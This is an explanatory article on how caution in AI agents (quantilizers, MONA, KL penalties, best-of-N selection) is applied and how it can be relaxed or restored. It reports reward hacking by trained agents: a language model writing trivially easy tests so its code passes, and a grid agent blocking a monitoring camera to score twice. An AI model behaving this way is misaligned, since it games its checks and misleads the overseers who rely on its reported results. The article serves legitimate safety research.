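# Conservatism at decision time and conservatism in the weights: how each can be reversed

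## What is conservatism in an AI agent, and what would it mean to reverse it?

Conservatism in an AI agent is any restriction that keeps the agent near behaviour its designers already trust, but reduces the reward it earns. Designers can apply the restriction while the agent is choosing an action, without changing its parameters, or they can train it into those parameters. The two methods may produce the same behaviour, but they differ in how they can be reversed if someone wants a bolder agent, perhaps because this one has proved reliable or because the caution does more harm than good.

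The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the first chapter of an online introduction to the field, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network that takes in a description of the situation and gives each available action a probability. The network's weights are the numbers inside it that training adjusts to change the agent's behaviour. As the agent acts, it receives a reward, a number that scores how good the state of affairs is, and training pushes the policy towards actions that bring a high total reward over time. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow a given situation or action.

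### Proxy reward and true value

Designers write the reward down or fit it to data, and it rarely captures everything they want. A self-driving car, for example, should arrive quickly, keep its passengers comfortable and obey traffic law. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) notes that many such factors are hard to measure and that designers must also weigh them against each other. The score the agent optimizes is therefore a proxy reward. The true value of an outcome is how well it matches what the designers actually want, and reward hacking is behaviour that scores high on the proxy reward but has low true value.

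In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained a language model to write test cases for a programming problem and then code that passes them. They rewarded the model for writing valid, correct tests and then for passing them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it scored low on good-quality held-out tests.

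A better proxy helps but is unlikely to remove the problem. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only when the proxy or the true reward is constant, and a constant reward gives an agent nothing to optimize. Designers can still restrict the agent's policy when they cannot perfect the reward.

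For that they need a reference policy: a trusted policy, often an imitation of human behaviour, from which they limit departures. Laidlaw and colleagues, who call it the base policy, build their definition of reward hacking on it. A proxy is reasonable, in their account, if it correlates with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when an agent that optimizes such a proxy ends up with less true reward than the reference policy would have earned:

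J(π, R_true) < J(π_ref, R_true)

Here J is the expected return, π the optimized policy and π_ref the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same inequality. Laidlaw and colleagues use a traffic simulation in which average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. When the researchers optimized for average speed, the correlation broke down and commutes became worse than under the reference policy. They found the same pattern in simulated pandemic control, in blood glucose regulation and in a language model trained on human feedback.

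### Why caution blocks good strategies along with exploits

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this mechanism extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. Strong optimization moves an agent out of the range where the proxy and the goal are correlated and into one where they may not be. This problem may not show up under weak optimization. An agent that stays near its reference policy stays in the range where there is some reason to trust the proxy.

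The unfamiliar region also holds strategies better than anything people have tried. In the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. The rules of Go settle who has won, so the reward behind that move was correct. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the reward may be wrong, a strategy nobody understands could be a discovery or an exploit, and overseers may not be able to tell which. Their method keeps an agent from learning harmful strategies of this kind, but it also keeps the agent from learning the very good ones.

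An invented example shows the difficulty in small. An agent has five possible actions.

| Action (invented example) | Probability under the reference policy | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 3 |
| D (rare good strategy) | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |
| E (exploit) | 0.01 | 5 | -5 |

An agent that follows the reference policy gets an expected true value of 1.66. An agent that maximizes the proxy reward chooses E, the worst action in the table. The proxy is accurate for A to D and fails only at E, which the reference policy almost never takes, so someone watching that policy could go a long time without noticing a problem. Restricting the agent to common actions rules out both D and E. The proxy reward can't be used to tell the two apart correctly, because it ranks E above D. Rarity does distinguish them here, but only because the example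 makes the exploit, E, rarer than the good strategy, D, which may not hold in practice.

How much an agent loses through caution is disputed, and depends on what the agent is compared with. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) constructs an idealized agent that avoids, with arbitrarily high probability, causing any unprecedented event of a specified class, without being given a definition of "bad". The paper also shows that such an agent can at least match the mentor it learns from, but this does not establish how much better than the mentor a bolder agent might have done. The construction is computable in practice only for very simple classes of models. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are less hopeful about agents that merely optimize less hard. They expect such agents to perform significantly worse, because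 the restriction applies to all of their planning and execution.

Measured reward is a proxy and can be a misleading guide to a model's true value. In the programming experiment, the cautiously trained model earned less measured reward than the ordinary one but did better on the held-out tests. A developer who saw only the measured reward would have been tempted to remove the restriction.

The right amount of caution can also change. Laidlaw and colleagues show that an agent needs less regularization, meaning a weaker pull towards the reference policy, when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. A developer who improves the proxy therefore has a reason to make the agent less cautious. Greater capability can be a reason to make it more cautious. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using their method on the systems of the day, whose capacity for harm they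 considered limited, and proposed it for much more capable ones. It therefore matters whether developers can adjust an agent's caution in both directions.

### Where the caution can sit

Decision-time conservatism is caution applied while an agent chooses an action, without changing its weights. The caution can be part of the rule for selecting actions, as in a quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction of a reference policy's actions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) credits this design to Jessica Taylor. The caution can also come from a filter outside the policy, such as a shield, which blocks or replaces actions it classes as unsafe.

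Weight-level conservatism comes from training and remains in the network's parameters. Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from the reference policy, and they measure the departure by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, works differently. An ordinary agent learns to maximize its immediate reward plus the rewards it can expect later. A MONA agent learns to maximize

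r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes that estimate without seeing how the action turns out, so later outcomes never reinforce an earlier step. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose individual steps look sensible to the overseer. Once training is over, the network contains no separate approval term that an operator could scale down.

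Shah and colleagues discuss quantilizers and myopic training together under the heading of limited optimization. This grouping makes sense for preventing reward hacking, but it hides the main difference for reversal, which is that an operator can edit a quantilizer's rule between two actions but has to retrain a myopic agent.

Caution can also come from other learned parts of an agent. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (Alver and Precup, 2022) compares two ways of using a learned model of the world. In decision-time planning, the agent runs the model forward from its current situation to choose one action. In background planning, it uses simulated experience to keep improving a stored value function, which it consults when it acts. Alver and Precup hypothesize that bad simulations from an immature model can permanently damage the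 value function in background planning, and that decision-time planning avoids this because its value function learns only from real experience.

They studied model error and did not test caution, but their reasoning carries over fairly well. A restriction that affects only the present choice has no effect once it is removed, while one that shapes what a value function learns from can have effects that last after its removal. The modern decision-time planner in their comparison also depends on a stored value function, because it searches only a limited number of steps ahead and relies on that function for everything beyond. If the value function had learned from an agent that never tried action D, the search would have a poor estimate of where D leads, however bold an operator made it. The same problem arises in planners that consider only the actions a learned network suggests. If D is not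 among them, a looser selection rule still cannot select it.

A decision-time setting is a number or switch that changes an agent's caution without retraining. It may control only part of the agent's caution, and how much depends on how the developers trained everything the setting acts on.

### Four tests of reversal

Cost and time are the easiest to judge. A decision-time planner computes its choice afresh in every situation, so a changed rule takes effect at the next action and adds almost no expense beyond the computing the agent already does. Changing weights requires a training run, with staff, hardware and checking.

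Developers also need to know how finely they can set the caution. Unlike a switch, a numerical setting can be adjusted in small steps, but a small step can still change behaviour a lot. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate this in Camera Dropbox, a toy grid in which an agent should push one block into a hole, monitored by a camera. The episode ends when the camera detects a block going in, so an agent that parks one block in front of the lens can score twice. The researchers varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps ahead over which training counts rewards. With a one-step horizon the agent did not learn to block the camera, but with longer horizons it did. When they added noise to the approval signal, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, so the good settings were those long enough for the task but too short for the agent to learn the exploit. Each new horizon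 also required computing a new policy, which is trivial on a small grid but takes a lot of compute for a large model.

A third test is what the developers must have kept for the reversal to be possible. They can loosen a limit on departures from a reference policy only if they still have that policy, or at least its probabilities. Restoring the weights from before cautious training requires a saved copy. Without one, the developers need enough of the training data and a working reward model (a network trained to predict the reward people would give) to train the current weights towards boldness.

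The hardest test is recovery, which is full when the relaxed agent performs as well as a comparable agent that was never made conservative. The definition of reward hacking instead compares an agent with its reference policy, and an agent can beat that policy comfortably but still fall well short of full recovery. Testing for full recovery also requires a second agent with the same architecture and a similar training budget but no caution, and developers may never have built one. Recovery also has to be measured in true value as well as proxy reward, because an agent that recovers all its lost proxy reward in the five-action table takes E.

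A low score also doesn't show by itself which kind of performance is missing. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports that agents trained with a learned approval signal under-optimized, but with less training than the roughly one million steps used in the original work. Longer training might change nothing, restore the missing capability, or bring back reward hacking. Those runs would keep the same caution in place, but the same outcomes are possible when someone relaxes an agent's caution.

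Being able to relax an agent's caution also does not imply being able to restore it afterwards. An operator can restore a decision-time setting as quickly as they relaxed it, but that does not undo what the agent did in the meantime. If the agent went on learning, its value function now reflects experience from the bold period. Developers can quickly restore caution in the weights if they saved the cautious weights, but otherwise they need another training run. Demski and Garrabrant add that, among more capable systems, a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its cautious rule when it improves itself or builds new agents. Restoring the setting on the original agent would not restore it in anything that agent had built.

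## What happens when a quantilizer's cut-off is changed?

A quantilizer has a single setting, the cut-off q, so it looks like the easiest kind of caution to reverse. The definition needs a reference policy D, which gives each action a probability D(a), and a proxy reward U that ranks the actions. Starting at the top of the ranking, the agent collects actions until they hold a share q of the reference policy's probability, then draws one of them at random in proportion to D. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the rule in three parts:

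- Q_q(a) = D(a)/q if a ranks above the threshold
- Q_q(a) = the probability left over, if a sits on the threshold
- Q_q(a) = 0 if a ranks below it

At q = 1, the quantilizer is the reference policy. As q approaches 0, it turns into an optimizer that chooses only among actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

### What the cut-off guarantees

A quantilizer makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy D. An action a above the threshold has probability exactly D(a)/q, the action on the threshold has at most that probability, and actions below it have probability zero.

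Suppose each action has a cost, zero or positive, that the proxy reward omits. The quantilizer is at most 1/q times as likely as the reference policy to take any given action, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times the reference policy's. MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) gives this factor as 10 for q = 0.1 and 100 for q = 0.01. The bound holds even if the operator doesn't know what the cost is or which actions carry it.

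Jessica Taylor turned this into a performance guarantee in 2016, and Carey restates it in a slightly more general form. He splits the true value of an action into U + I, where U is the proxy reward and I is the implicit reward, meaning everything the designers care about but left out of U. The guarantee has two conditions. The reference policy must do tolerably well on the omitted part, so that its average implicit reward is at least -k, and no action may have an implicit reward above some constant c. Then

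E_Q[U + I] ≥ E_Q[U] - k/q - c(1 - q)/q

where E_Q is the average over the quantilizer's choices. If c = 0, the proxy may overstate an action's true value but never understates it, and the guarantee is simply the expected proxy reward minus k/q. Lowering q raises the proxy reward and also raises the deduction.

Taylor also proved that, for any other way of choosing among the reference policy's actions, some quantilizer has a worst case at least as good. If a strategy gives any probability to an action that has zero probability under the reference policy, there is no limit to how bad its worst case can be. When the actions form a continuum, such strategies include any method that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to the demonstrations.

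The five-action example from the previous section illustrates both terms. The proxy overstates the value of the exploit E by 10 and of no other action, and the reference policy takes E with probability 0.01, so k = 0.01 × 10 = 0.1.

| Cut-off q | Actions the agent can take | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | 1.76 | 1.66 |
| 0.2 | C, D, E | 3.30 | 2.80 |
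| 0.05 | D, E | 4.20 | 2.20 |
| 0.02 | D, E | 4.50 | -0.50 |
| 0.01 | E | 5.00 | -5.00 |

Subtracting 0.1/q from the proxy reward gives the true value in every row, because the proxy overvalues only the top-ranked action. A developer who knew k could find the best cut-off, 0.2, without knowing which action was the exploit. But developers rarely know k, and the proxy reward, which they can watch, keeps rising as q falls. Demski and Garrabrant describe the cut-off as a knob that appears to improve performance while adding risk, until a failure that may be sudden. In this example, the agent does worse than its reference policy once q falls below about 0.038.

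No cut-off gives the agent close to the value of 4 that it would get by always choosing D. Any cut-off low enough to favour D also includes E, and makes E more probable than it is under the reference policy.

### When imitation or full optimization has the better guarantee

Much depends on the condition that implicit reward has an upper limit. Carey works out what happens without it. Suppose that hidden harm has a limit, so that I is never below -c, but hidden benefit has none. Full optimization then guarantees the highest available proxy reward minus c, and imitation guarantees the reference policy's average proxy reward minus k. No strategy can guarantee more than the larger of those two figures, so a quantilizer with an intermediate cut-off is never the safest choice. (Carey's printed theorem claims that each figure separately caps every strategy, but his proof supports only the weaker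 statement.)

If hidden harm and hidden benefit are both unlimited, only imitating the reference policy keeps a guarantee. That policy might include some actions with enormous hidden benefits and others with enormous hidden harms, so that the benefits and harms roughly cancel. A quantilizer can concentrate on the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. MIRI reports the same weakness where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

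Lowering q from 1 may therefore replace a larger guarantee with a smaller one or remove the only guarantee. The outcome depends on what the proxy omits, which the operator can't determine by examining the agent. A pinball score that ignores one forbidden trick omits only harm, but it is much harder to argue the same of a profit measure when the agent's decisions affect a whole economy.

### Many decisions in a row

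The 1/q bound covers one choice. If an agent applies the same cut-off at each of T steps, each step can become up to 1/q times more likely and the factors multiply, so a whole sequence can become up to (1/q)^T times more likely than under the reference policy. Going from the top half of actions (q = 0.5) to the top quarter (q = 0.25) loosens the bound only from 2 to 4 for a single choice, but from 1,024 to 1,048,576 over ten steps.

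A sequence of actions can be dangerous even if no single action is. For example, an agent that types a program one character at a time could pick a fairly ordinary character at every step and end up with malicious code that no human in the reference data would have written. MIRI mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Designers can avoid the compounding by ranking complete plans and applying the cut-off once, which keeps the bound at 1/q however long the plan is. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) develops a version of this for finite Markov decision processes, in which the next situation depends only on the current one and the action taken. Kosoy shows that the resulting policy needs only the current situation to choose an action, and gives an algorithm that computes the policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not qualitatively harder than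 ordinary optimization. Her method generalizes repeated quantilization under the assumption that harms are independent. The malicious program breaks that assumption because its harm comes from the combination of keystrokes.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks adapted from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of simulated environments. In each task he gave the agents a proxy reward that differed from the score he cared about.

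| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward | Behaviour of the agent trained on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | -1 for each step taken | Stayed on the right-hand hill short of the finish |
| Hopper-RR | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time upright plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball-RR | 380 | In-game score | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

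He played Mountain Car himself, produced the Hopper demonstrations with a student volunteer, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. To build a quantilizer, he ranked whole demonstrations by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them (behavioural cloning). He compared these networks with one that imitated all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

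The quantilizers got more true reward than the proxy-maximizing agents on all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but those with larger cut-offs barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey reports in the abstract that quantilization outperforms baselines on these tasks, but it outperformed imitation only in Hopper.

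The pattern also doesn't follow the theory. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because its implicit reward can't exceed zero. Hopper has no such guarantee, but forward lean correlated with good performance among the human players, so the demonstrations with the most lean were also better to copy. The quality of the top demonstrations seems to have mattered more than whether the task met Taylor's condition.

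Small samples may explain some of the rest. A cut-off of 0.01 leaves about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, where Carey saw no clear trend as q changed. He names two sources of error that the theory leaves out: the quantilizers had only samples from the reference distribution, and the networks copied the top fraction only approximately.

Carey trained a separate network for each value of q, so changing the cut-off meant filtering the demonstrations again and retraining. A quantilizer is usually an example of decision-time conservatism, but the same mathematical rule can also be trained into the weights, as it was in Carey's quantilizers.

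### Loosening a trained quantilizer without retraining it

A developer who has only the trained network can still move the cut-off in one direction. Take a quantilizer with cut-off q1, treat its output as a new reference policy and quantilize that with cut-off q2, using the same proxy reward. The original gives each action in its top group a probability D(a)/q1. The best fraction q2 of that distribution consists of the actions that held the top q1·q2 of D, and each of these now has probability

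(D(a)/q1)/q2 = D(a)/(q1·q2)

That is the definition of a quantilizer with cut-off q1·q2. Leftover probability at the threshold works the same way. In the five-action example, a network trained at q = 0.2 takes C, D and E with probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Keeping the top quarter of its choices leaves D at 0.8 and E at 0.2, which is the same agent as in the table's row for q = 0.05.

To lower the cut-off in practice, an operator would draw a batch of samples from the network, score them and choose at random among the best. The resulting agent matches one trained at the lower cut-off if the network copied its target accurately and both use the same proxy reward. It needs more computation per decision, since going from q = 0.5 to q = 0.01 means keeping about one sample in fifty.

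The operation can't widen the cut-off, because q2 is at most 1 and so the product is never larger than q1. The trained network gives A and B no probability, so there is none to restore. Real networks usually leave a little probability on behaviour they did not learn to copy, but not necessarily in the reference policy's proportions. A developer can easily make a trained quantilizer bolder at decision time, but making it more cautious means widening the cut-off, which is possible only if someone has kept the original reference policy or the full set of demonstrations.

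Changing the proxy reward is also a problem for the trained network. If the old proxy ranked a good action too low, training has already excluded that action, and re-ranking the network's samples with a better proxy won't bring it back. A quantilizer that still samples directly from the reference policy would make that action available again as soon as the proxy was corrected.

Changing the cut-off can't always restore full performance, because a quantilizer at any cut-off only takes actions that the reference policy takes. It can't match an unrestricted agent whose best strategy no demonstrator ever used. If the reference policy takes an action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer can take it in principle, but needs around a million samples to find it.

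### Objections to quantilizers

MIRI concedes that the method depends strongly on how designers specify the reference distribution. A very accurate model of a person in a particular situation might put nearly all its probability on the one thing that person would do, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Designers could vary the circumstances a little, for example by reordering the options or rewording the question, and use the spread of answers as the reference distribution. That would produce more variety, but some of it would be arbitrary, and small changes can make a person's choice worse.

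Another objection holds that a quantilizer is much like an optimizer with a short output. A cut-off of 2^-n amounts to n bits of selection, so q = 0.01 is about 6.6 bits. If strategies are drawn at random from the reference distribution and numbered, about one in every 2^n belongs to the top fraction, and an optimizer that can output only slightly more than n bits can identify one by its number. Conversely, if the reference distribution favours strategies with short descriptions, any n-bit strategy has a probability of roughly 2^-n, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller cut-off scores at least as well as the best of them. If a short output is not enough reason to trust a powerful optimizer, then on this argument there is no reason to trust a quantilizer either.

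This equivalence applies only to scores. The optimizer always takes the highest-scoring strategy it can express, while the quantilizer chooses at random from the whole top group and keeps the 1/q limit on expected hidden cost. How useful that limit is depends on the reference distribution. If the distribution gives dangerous strategies far less probability than q, the quantilizer will seldom pick one. That may be true of a distribution built from human behaviour but not of one that favours short programs.

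Another objection is that a cut-off that applies everywhere also restricts decisions where the proxy is accurate. If the proxy in the five-action example were accurate for every action, a quantilizer with q = 0.2 would still earn 3.30 where an optimizer earned 5. With a decision-time cut-off, an operator could partly address this by keeping q close to 1 for actions that are hard to undo and lowering it for routine ones. The operator would need a reliable way to tell the two apart, and many low cut-offs would still compound over a long task. With a trained quantilizer, varying q would also require a separate network for each level of caution, or one cautious network plus reranking.

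The wiki entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a close relative of it is widely used.

### Choosing the best of N samples

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them and the system returns the one with the highest score. The system can return an answer only if the model writes it, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's probability in a single draw, so N has the same role as 1/q. The selection is less even than a quantilizer's, because it favours the highest-scoring answers but sometimes returns a mediocre one. In the five-action example, its expected true value peaks at 2.47 with seven samples, then falls to 1.99 with 20 and -1.71 with 100.

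Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain the rise and fall with a bound on regret, the shortfall in true reward compared with some better policy:

regret ≲ R_max · C · log(R_max/ε)/N + √(N · ε²)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's own answers, and ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". C measures how poorly the base model's answers cover those of the better policy. Drawing more samples shrinks the first term, because the batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but enlarges the second, because the batch also includes rare answers on which the reward model is less accurate.

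Coverage limits how much boldness an operator can recover. For a policy that always takes D in the five-action example, C is 1/0.04, or 25. If the reference policy took D a hundred times less often, C would be 2,500. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, however much computing it uses, there are problems where the regret is at least a quarter of √(C · ε²). If the base model rarely produces good answers, loosening the selection rule can't compensate unless the reward model is very accurate.

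They also point out that N sets both the amount of computing and the amount of caution. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, has a separate caution parameter, which sets the agent's penalty for concentrating on answers that are rare under the base model. For any fixed value of that parameter, the method's guarantee holds however large N becomes. In tests with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, on school mathematics problems, best-of-N with 8,192 samples and the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the new method left it about the same. With the strongest reward model, both methods raised accuracy by 12 to 13%. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers tuned its caution parameter but left N fixed for best-of-N.

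An operator still has to find the right setting. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the hacking threshold as the point beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising. It presents a theorem that, for best-of-N and some related methods, true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. If this always held, an operator could loosen the setting until performance dropped and then stop.

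As printed, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too strong. Suppose the proxy puts poor answers in its top tenth, excellent ones in its top thousandth and exploits in its top millionth. As N grows, true reward falls, then rises, then falls again. We should expect one turning point in the simpler case where the proxy goes wrong only at the top of its range. Khalaf and colleagues also allow for a single turning point where true reward drops at first and improves later. In that case, someone who tested only small relaxations would mistakenly conclude that the caution should stay.

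Their experiments do show the familiar peak. In one, they took 60,000 responses from a small language model and made the proxy wrong only on the 5% it scored highest. They then replaced strict best-of-N with soft best-of-N, which is more likely to pick higher-scoring candidates but doesn't always take the top one. With a well-chosen degree of softness, expected true reward was about 10% higher from around 50 samples onwards. The degree of softness is easy to change, but choosing it with their tuning method, HedgeTune, requires a one-time calibration on answers with known true rewards, or with scores from a more trustworthy and expensive judge.

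Softer selection helps only up to a point. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers robot controllers that choose among candidate movements. With 75 candidates and well-chosen soft settings, the controllers completed tasks safely about 8 to 9 percentage points more often than the unsteered policy, which did so 43.8% of the time. With a very soft setting, most of that gain disappeared.

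*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead builds caution into the score by subtracting a penalty when a response looks unlike the base model's typical output. An operator can relax this caution by reducing the penalty's weight. In the five-action example, though, the penalty would apply to D as well as E.

Best-of-N is easier to reverse than Carey's trained quantilizers. The operator can change N for the next prompt, which then requires generating N answers, and setting N to 1 restores the base model exactly. This holds only while the selection stays outside the weights. Khalaf and colleagues cite several projects that fine-tune a model to imitate its own best-of-N output, which avoids generating N answers to each prompt. If such a model copies best-of-10 perfectly, taking the best of five of its answers is the same as taking the best of 50 from the original. The operator needs the original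 weights to get a single unselected answer.

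## Can the strength of a KL penalty be changed after training?

A KL penalty acts on a model during training, but an operator who still has both the trained model and its reference policy can often use them to estimate, without another training run, what a stronger or weaker penalty would have produced. The estimate gets worse as the new strength moves further from the original, and it also depends on how well the first training run worked.

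### How the penalty shapes the policy

Developers who train with a KL penalty look for the policy π that maximizes

E_π[r(y)] - β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is an action, or a language model's whole response to a prompt, r(y) is its proxy reward, and the KL coefficient β sets the price of departing from the reference policy π_ref. The divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves the problem in a few lines. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective, so every response must satisfy

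r(y) - β · (log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) = the same constant

Solving for π(y) gives

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. When β is large, the factors are nearly equal and the model behaves much like the reference policy. When β is small, the highest-scoring responses dominate.

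In this solution, β appears only as a divisor of the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) notes that β can be absorbed into the reward, so doubling both β and the reward produces the same policy. After training, the network's weights reflect the result of that division. The network uses neither r nor β when it answers, so an operator has no number to edit.

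The five-action example from the first section shows what each choice of β would have produced.

| KL coefficient β | Probability of D | Probability of E | Expected proxy reward | Expected true value | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.040 | 0.010 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.022 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.108 | 0.045 | 2.29 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.213 | 0.145 | 3.02 | 1.57 | 0.69 |
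| 0.5 | 0.284 | 0.524 | 4.28 | -0.97 | 2.51 |

True value peaks at about 1.85, near β = 2, and drops below the reference policy's once β is less than about 1.08. A quantilizer reached 2.80 on the same actions. The peak is lower here because the exponential factor always multiplies E's probability by more than D's, while a quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above its threshold by the same amount.

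### Recovering another strength from two saved models

Suppose a developer trained at β = 2 and now wants the model that β = 1 would have produced. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, show how to get it without retraining. They start by reading the reward back out of the trained policy. Taking logarithms of the solution above gives

r(y)/β = log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + log Z

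Both models assign a probability to any given response, so the ratio of the two probabilities determines the scaled reward, apart from Z, which is the same for every response to a given prompt.

A model trained with coefficient β/s would have multiplied the reference probabilities by exp(s · r(y)/β), which is exp(r(y)/β) raised to the power s. Substituting the recovered reward, and letting the constant cancel, gives

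π_(β/s)(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (π_β(y)/π_ref(y))^s

The operator can set the realignment factor s (λ in the paper's notation) at decision time, without the reward model or the original value of β. The formula returns the reference policy at s = 0 and the trained model at s = 1. Above 1, it returns a model less tied to the reference than any the developer has trained. In the five-action example, s = 2 should turn the β = 2 policy into the β = 1 policy.

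| Action | Reference probability | Probability at β = 2 | Ratio | Reference × ratio² | After rescaling to total 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.302 | 0.604 | 0.182 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.298 | 0.216 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.246 | 1.642 | 0.404 | 0.294 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.108 | 2.707 | 0.293 | 0.213 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.045 | 4.463 | 0.199 | 0.145 |

The last column gives A through E the same probabilities as the earlier table's row for β = 1. Setting s = 0.5 instead would give the β = 4 policy. The trained quantilizer in the previous section could only become bolder, because training had removed its low-ranked actions. A KL-trained policy still gives some probability to every action the reference policy might take, so an operator can make it bolder or more conservative.

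A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each possible next token it computes a score called a logit, then converts the logits into probabilities. Logits are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, so multiplying powers of probabilities amounts to adding multiples of logits. Liu and colleagues therefore run both models at each step and sample the next token from

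s · h_β + (1 - s) · h_ref

where h_β and h_ref are the two models' logits. At s = 2, this is twice the trained model's logits minus the reference model's.

The method is approximate because it works token by token, while the exact formula applies to whole responses. For example, a reference model might open with X or Y equally often. After X, it continues well or badly with equal chance, and training multiplies the relative probabilities of those two responses by 3 and 1. Y has only one continuation, with a multiplier of 2. The average multiplier is 2 for both openings, so the trained model still chooses each half the time, as does the token-by-token method at s = 2. But the exact formula squares the multipliers of whole responses before averaging, which gives 5 for X and 4 for Y, so X should have a probability of 5/9. The token-by-token method misses this because the logits for the first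 token reflect the average of the multipliers that follow, not their spread. There is no error at s = 0, where the method reproduces the reference model, or at s = 1, where it reproduces the trained model.

The formula also extends to several rewards. If developers train one model per reward from the same reference, an operator can give each model its own factor, and could in principle relax the effect of one reward while leaving another in place. The operator needs all of those models at decision time.

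### How closely realigned models match retrained ones

Liu and colleagues first tested the method where they knew the reward exactly. They trained Google's T5-small language model to summarize news articles, with a reward of 0 for summaries of 40 to 50 tokens and -1 for all others. They trained one model at β = 0.1 and realigned it to other strengths, then trained separate models from the start at those strengths for comparison. The realigned and retrained models earned similar rewards and produced similar spreads of summary length.

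Length is a poor proxy for quality, since a model can score perfectly by copying the article and cutting it off at the right length. As the penalty weakened, PaLM 2, a larger Google model, preferred the summaries less often, whether they came from realigned or retrained models. Realignment therefore reproduced both the gain in reward and the harm from a weaker penalty.

A more realistic test used Reddit posts and a reward model fitted to human preferences between summaries. The model was again trained at β = 0.1, and s then ranged from 0.5 to 10, which corresponds to coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2 compared the models' summaries of 1,000 posts and preferred those generated with s above 1 to the original model's. Retraining with weaker penalties confirmed that the original penalty had been too strong. In a second version, with a different training method, realignment correctly indicated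 that the original penalty had been too weak.

Realigned and retrained models performed similarly in PaLM 2's judgments, even above s = 1. Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model assigned a higher average log-probability per token to the summary that people preferred. The two kinds of model were close on this measure at small s, but the gap widened as s grew, and the researchers accept that the method is no longer a good approximation in that range. A judge that compares finished summaries may miss differences in the underlying probabilities.

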